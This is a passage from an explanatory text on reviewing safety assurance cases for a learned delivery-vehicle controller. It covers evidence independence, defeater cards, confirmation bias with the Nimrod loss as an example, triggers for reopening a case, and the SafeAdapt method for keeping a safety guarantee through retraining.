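The policy's inputs may explain some of this. The 48 readings show where things are, but do not include the remaining energy or the time already spent in zones. The policy therefore cannot switch to a more direct route when energy is low, or start avoiding every zone once it has used 18 of its 20 timesteps. Adding both values to its inputs before retraining would be sensible.

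### Three lines of evidence from one simulator

The model check adds much less to the internal and independent tests than it seems to, because the model takes its probabilities from the trials. Suppose that 400 of the 5,000 trials pass through a certain state, and 100 of those hit the obstacle on the next step. The model then gives that state a collision probability of one quarter. It also sends 8 per cent of its missions through the state, because it copies the frequencies of all the earlier steps. It therefore predicts 100 collisions by this route in 5,000 missions, the same number as in the trials.

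The same argument applies to every state and to arrivals. If the team used plain frequencies, followed each trial to its end and kept the same mix of starting states, the model's 60.4 and 5.8 per cent are the results of the 5,000 trials. The model's agreement with the test results therefore does not independently confirm them.

The printed formulas for the model check also contain an error. The model labels a collision $m=2$ and arrival $m=3$, but the properties require

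$$P(m=2) \ge 0.6 \quad\text{and}\quad P(m=3) \le 0.1$$

Under the properties as written, a vehicle would pass if it hit the obstacle on at least 60 per cent of missions and seldom arrived. The reported results fit the intended meaning, so the labels were probably swapped only in the paper. The third property adds up the time in unsafe zones until $m=2$. PRISM normally returns infinity for such a total if $m$ might never reach 2, and neither arrival nor a collision is certain here. The reported 17.52 must therefore come from a different property. The assessor should ask for the files that the team ran.

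All the evidence also comes from one simulator, Safety-Gymnasium. Imrie and colleagues state that it can capture the vehicle's dynamics and environment perfectly. This statement is harmless while the vehicle exists only in the simulator, and they plan a later demonstration with a physical robot. For a real vehicle, the statement would need the same evidence as claim 2, that the simulator is valid. The simulated vehicle uses energy at a constant rate, whereas a real one would use more when accelerating or climbing. If this extra energy use made real missions fail, every column of the results table would be too optimistic.

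Suppose three lines of evidence each have a 5 per cent chance of wrongly supporting the controller. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong together about once in 8,000 cases. But if there is a 4 per cent chance that the simulator has a fault that makes all three wrong, the chance that they are wrong together is at least one in 25. More simulated trials would not reduce that chance, but a few dozen missions with a physical vehicle might, because errors in that evidence could have a different cause.

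### How to review each claim

The objections above came from asking how each claim could be false even though its evidence looked good. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) makes this question part of writing the case and distinguishes two kinds of challenge. A rebuttal is evidence that the claim is false, such as the average of 23.48 timesteps near the obstacle. An undercutting challenge is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim, as when an average is used to support a limit on every mission. Reviewers who look only for rebuttals will miss undercutting challenges, because the numbers can all be correct.

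Hawkins applies the method to an insulin pump whose hazard log listed low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. One challenge was that earlier pumps had caused allergic reactions, so the developers added a fourth hazard and a claim about it. Another was that users might modify the pump, which the developers rebutted with tests showing that it was tamper-proof. A team can also answer a challenge by documenting why it trusts a piece of evidence, by setting a rule for operators, or by monitoring for the problem in service. Hawkins advises concentrating on challenges that could seriously threaten the case, since a long list of trivial ones would make the serious ones hard to find.

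The reviewer can find shared assumptions by listing what must be true for each piece of evidence to count, then looking for entries that recur. For the delivery vehicle, all the evidence depends on the simulator, the single obstacle and the uniform random positions. The reviewer can then compare the wording of each claim with the quantity the team measured. The two should agree on the outcome, the unit of exposure, the conditions and whether the claim is about an average or every case.

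Some doubts will remain, and the case should record them where the next reviewer will find them. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, propose a standard form for this, with a card for each defeater, or reason to doubt a claim. They drew 16 criteria from 46 papers and grouped them under six questions. A card for the time in unsafe zones might look like this:

| Question | Entry |
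|---|---|
| What? | The tests report average time in the zones, but SR2 limits the time on a mission |
| Who? | An independent assessor with experience of statistical testing |
| When? | During review of the first verification results |
| Where? | SR2, in both the random and the near-obstacle trials |
| Why does it matter? | Up to 369 of the 500 random missions could have exceeded the limit |
| How will the team deal with it? | Count violations in new trials and add time in the zones to the policy's inputs. Remaining doubt: exposure after the vehicle stops. Review again if the zones change |

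The form also records rejected challenges and the reasons for rejecting them. Gohar and colleagues tried it on two case studies but left user studies to future work, so nobody yet knows whether the cards help reviewers find more faults.

### Do assurance cases invite confirmation bias?

People who set out to argue that a system is safe may look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, has made this criticism in several papers. As Hawkins summarises them, she also objects that teams often write the case after finishing the design, as happened with the QCar, and that writing it can become a paperwork exercise.

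The standard example is the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan in September 2006. In *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013), Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, describes how fuel leaked onto an exposed hot pipe and caught fire, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers, and Haddon-Cave called it "virtually worthless as a safety tool". According to Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'*, the review found a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

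Both critics and supporters of safety cases can use this example. The document gave false reassurance about an aircraft with a fatal fault, but Haddon-Cave also concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss. He objected to how people had prepared this one. A learned controller can encourage the same assumption of safety as the Nimrod's 30 years of flying. If a policy has completed 10,000 simulated missions, the people writing its case may find it hard to believe that they have missed an important hazard.

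Some people in the field question whether assurance cases make confirmation bias worse. In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, a mailing-list discussion, Ladkin (2014) asked why assessors in civil aerospace don't suffer from it too if it is such a big problem. A contributor to another thread, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, knew of companies that present the same material for the same equipment under both systems and saw no sign of a systematic bias. These are informal impressions, and people would find it hard to notice a bias they all share. By contrast, Chris Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports research showing that producing a case free of the bias is extremely difficult or even impossible.

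The usual remedy is independent review. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) considers competent outside reviewers a good defence but notes that they are usually involved only occasionally, and mostly towards the end. It recommends that developers write counterclaims throughout, and also describes a countercase, an assurance case for the opposite conclusion. A countercase for the delivery vehicle would argue that the vehicle is not acceptably safe, citing the near-obstacle trials, the stranded vehicles and the untested limit on each mission. An assessor could then compare two arguments instead of having only one to approve.

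Developers seem to record defeaters rarely, at least in public. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) describes a search of papers from 2004 to 2024 for safety arguments that included defeaters. The researchers often found partial assurance cases that mentioned none. Even after adding arguments of their own, they had only six to analyse.

There is little evidence that either the cases or the remedies work. *Moving From SMS to Safety Case* (Zotov, 2021) reports that the recurring major accidents in the North Sea oil industry ceased after safety cases became compulsory there. There was no comparison group, so other changes made in the same period could explain the improvement. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) work at York, where much of the method originated, yet in *Safety Cases* they describe the evidence for its value as weak. They accept confirmation bias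 as a credible criticism but reject the idea that teams only ever write cases at the end. The main earlier study of effectiveness relied on published literature and on interviews in which people assessed their own practice.

Habli and colleagues outline a better study, which would compare a structured safety case, a detailed hazard log and the usual DO-178C documents by counting software-related safety events over five years. They suggest that a more rigorous argument might have little effect on safety events for conventional aircraft brakes but reduce them for software that taxis an uncrewed aircraft. If so, learned controllers would be among the systems that benefit most from a good case. But this is a hypothesis, and they doubt that industry would pay to test it.

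The newer remedies have no better support. Hawkins illustrates his method with the pump and reports no comparison with ordinary practice. An organisation could run a small trial in which two groups of reviewers receive the same case, containing known errors such as swapped labels or an average in place of a limit. One group would write a countercase first. The organisation should count false objections as well as errors found.

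Until somebody does this, an assessor shouldn't give a case extra credit for having a section headed "counter-arguments". The assessor learns more from what the developers changed in response to challenges. If they raised 30 objections, rebutted all 30 and changed nothing, they may have chosen objections they already knew how to answer.

### What reopens a case

Approval applies to one version of the controller under stated conditions. Several kinds of change can undermine that approval, and they affect different parts of the five-claim argument for a frozen policy.

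| Change | Claims to examine again | What to do first |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining, however small | 2 to 5: simulator, policy, installed software, protection | Check the simulator on the states that the new policy visits, then run new tests |
| New operating conditions, such as a second obstacle | 1, 2, 3 and 5: requirements, simulator, policy, protection | Repeat the hazard analysis for the new conditions |
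| New sensors, motors or computer | 2 to 5 | Compare the new equipment with the simulator and repeat whole episodes on it |
| A failure in the field | Any of the five | Find the cause and the claim that should have excluded it |

A dismissed challenge can also become valid later. For example, the delivery vehicle's team could fairly dismiss a challenge about a second obstacle while the site has only one, but not after the operator parks a trailer there. Hawkins recommends keeping the history of challenges and answers for readers who need it, even though the main diagram is clearer without it. Lee and colleagues propose software that updates the case after each round of design or testing, and a registry that stores the validated versions so oversight bodies can trace the changes.

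A single serious accident should reopen the case immediately. For failures that the requirements allow at some rate, the team should choose a trigger before deployment. Suppose the delivery vehicle went into service with a collision rate of 5.4 per cent, and the team agreed to reopen the case after six or more collisions in the first 40 missions. If the rate stayed the same, the chance of a false alarm would be about 2 per cent. If the real rate were 20 per cent, the chance of reopening the case would be about 84 per cent. A team that repeats the check every 40 missions will have more false alarms, and should allow for them when setting the threshold.

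Near misses and interventions by the runtime monitor are also useful triggers because they happen more often. If the monitor intervenes twice as often as it did in testing, something has changed, even if nobody has been hurt.

### Carrying a guarantee across an update

Producing all the evidence again after every update takes a lot of work, so it would help to carry some of it over. *SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) offers a way to do this for one type of guarantee. Its method retrains a policy for a new task while proving that the policy remains safe on the old one.

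The method starts with a rule that labels an action unsafe if it could lead to an unsafe state on the next step. A program uses this rule to list every state in which at least one action is unsafe, together with the safe actions there. The method then calculates how far each of the network's weights can move before the policy might choose an unsafe action in one of the listed states. For example, a weight of 0.80 might be able to vary between 0.75 and 0.85. Verifiers normally calculate interval bounds over a range of inputs, but this method calculates them over a range of weights. The proof applies to every combination of weights within the limits.

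The program cannot easily work with "the highest-scoring action is safe", because that is either true or false and gives no direction for improvement. It uses the total probability that the policy gives to the safe actions. If no listed state has more than $M$ safe actions, it is enough that in each of those states

$$\sum_{a \text{ safe}} \pi(a \mid s) > \frac{M}{1+M}$$

When two actions are safe, their combined probability must exceed two thirds. The more probable of them then has a probability above one third, while all the unsafe actions together have less than one third, so the policy's most probable action is safe. This condition is sufficient for safety but not necessary, so some safe policies fail it.

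Retraining then proceeds as usual, except that after each update the program moves any weight outside its permitted range back to the nearest limit. As long as the policy always takes its highest-scoring action, it never takes an unsafe action on the old task.

Anisimov and colleagues tested this on small grid worlds. In Frozen Lake, the policy must cross a 4-by-4 grid without falling into a hole, and the holes are in different places in the second task. They compared the method with unrestricted retraining and with elastic weight consolidation, which discourages but does not forbid changes to important weights. The table gives averages over ten random seeds.

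| Policy | Safe episodes, old task | Success, old task | Success, new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Unrestricted retraining | 10% | 0% | 100% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 60% | 30% | 100% |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 90% | 100% |

The second row is a good reason to reopen a case after any retraining. The policy learned the new task perfectly but became unsafe on the old one in nine runs out of ten, and tests on the new task alone would not have shown this.

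The advantage was smaller in a second game, where the policy collects apples and must avoid poisoned ones. All three retraining methods kept every episode on the old task safe, although only SafeAdapt could guarantee it. The SafeAdapt policy's average reward on the old task also fell from 1.96 to 0.91. The guarantee covers safety but not performance, so the team would have to retest requirements such as the delivery vehicle's 60 per cent arrival rate.

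The guarantee also covers only the old task, so if an operator moves a controller to a new site, the proof still applies to the old site but doesn't cover hazards at the new one. In Frozen Lake, the policy's inputs include which task it is doing, but a real controller might not have that input.

SafeAdapt needs a finite list of states. The delivery vehicle has 48 continuous readings, and dividing them into cells would produce far too many cells to list. The original policy must also pass the safety check before retraining starts. A policy that hits the obstacle on 5.4 per cent of missions would fail that check, so SafeAdapt would stop without certifying any range of weights.
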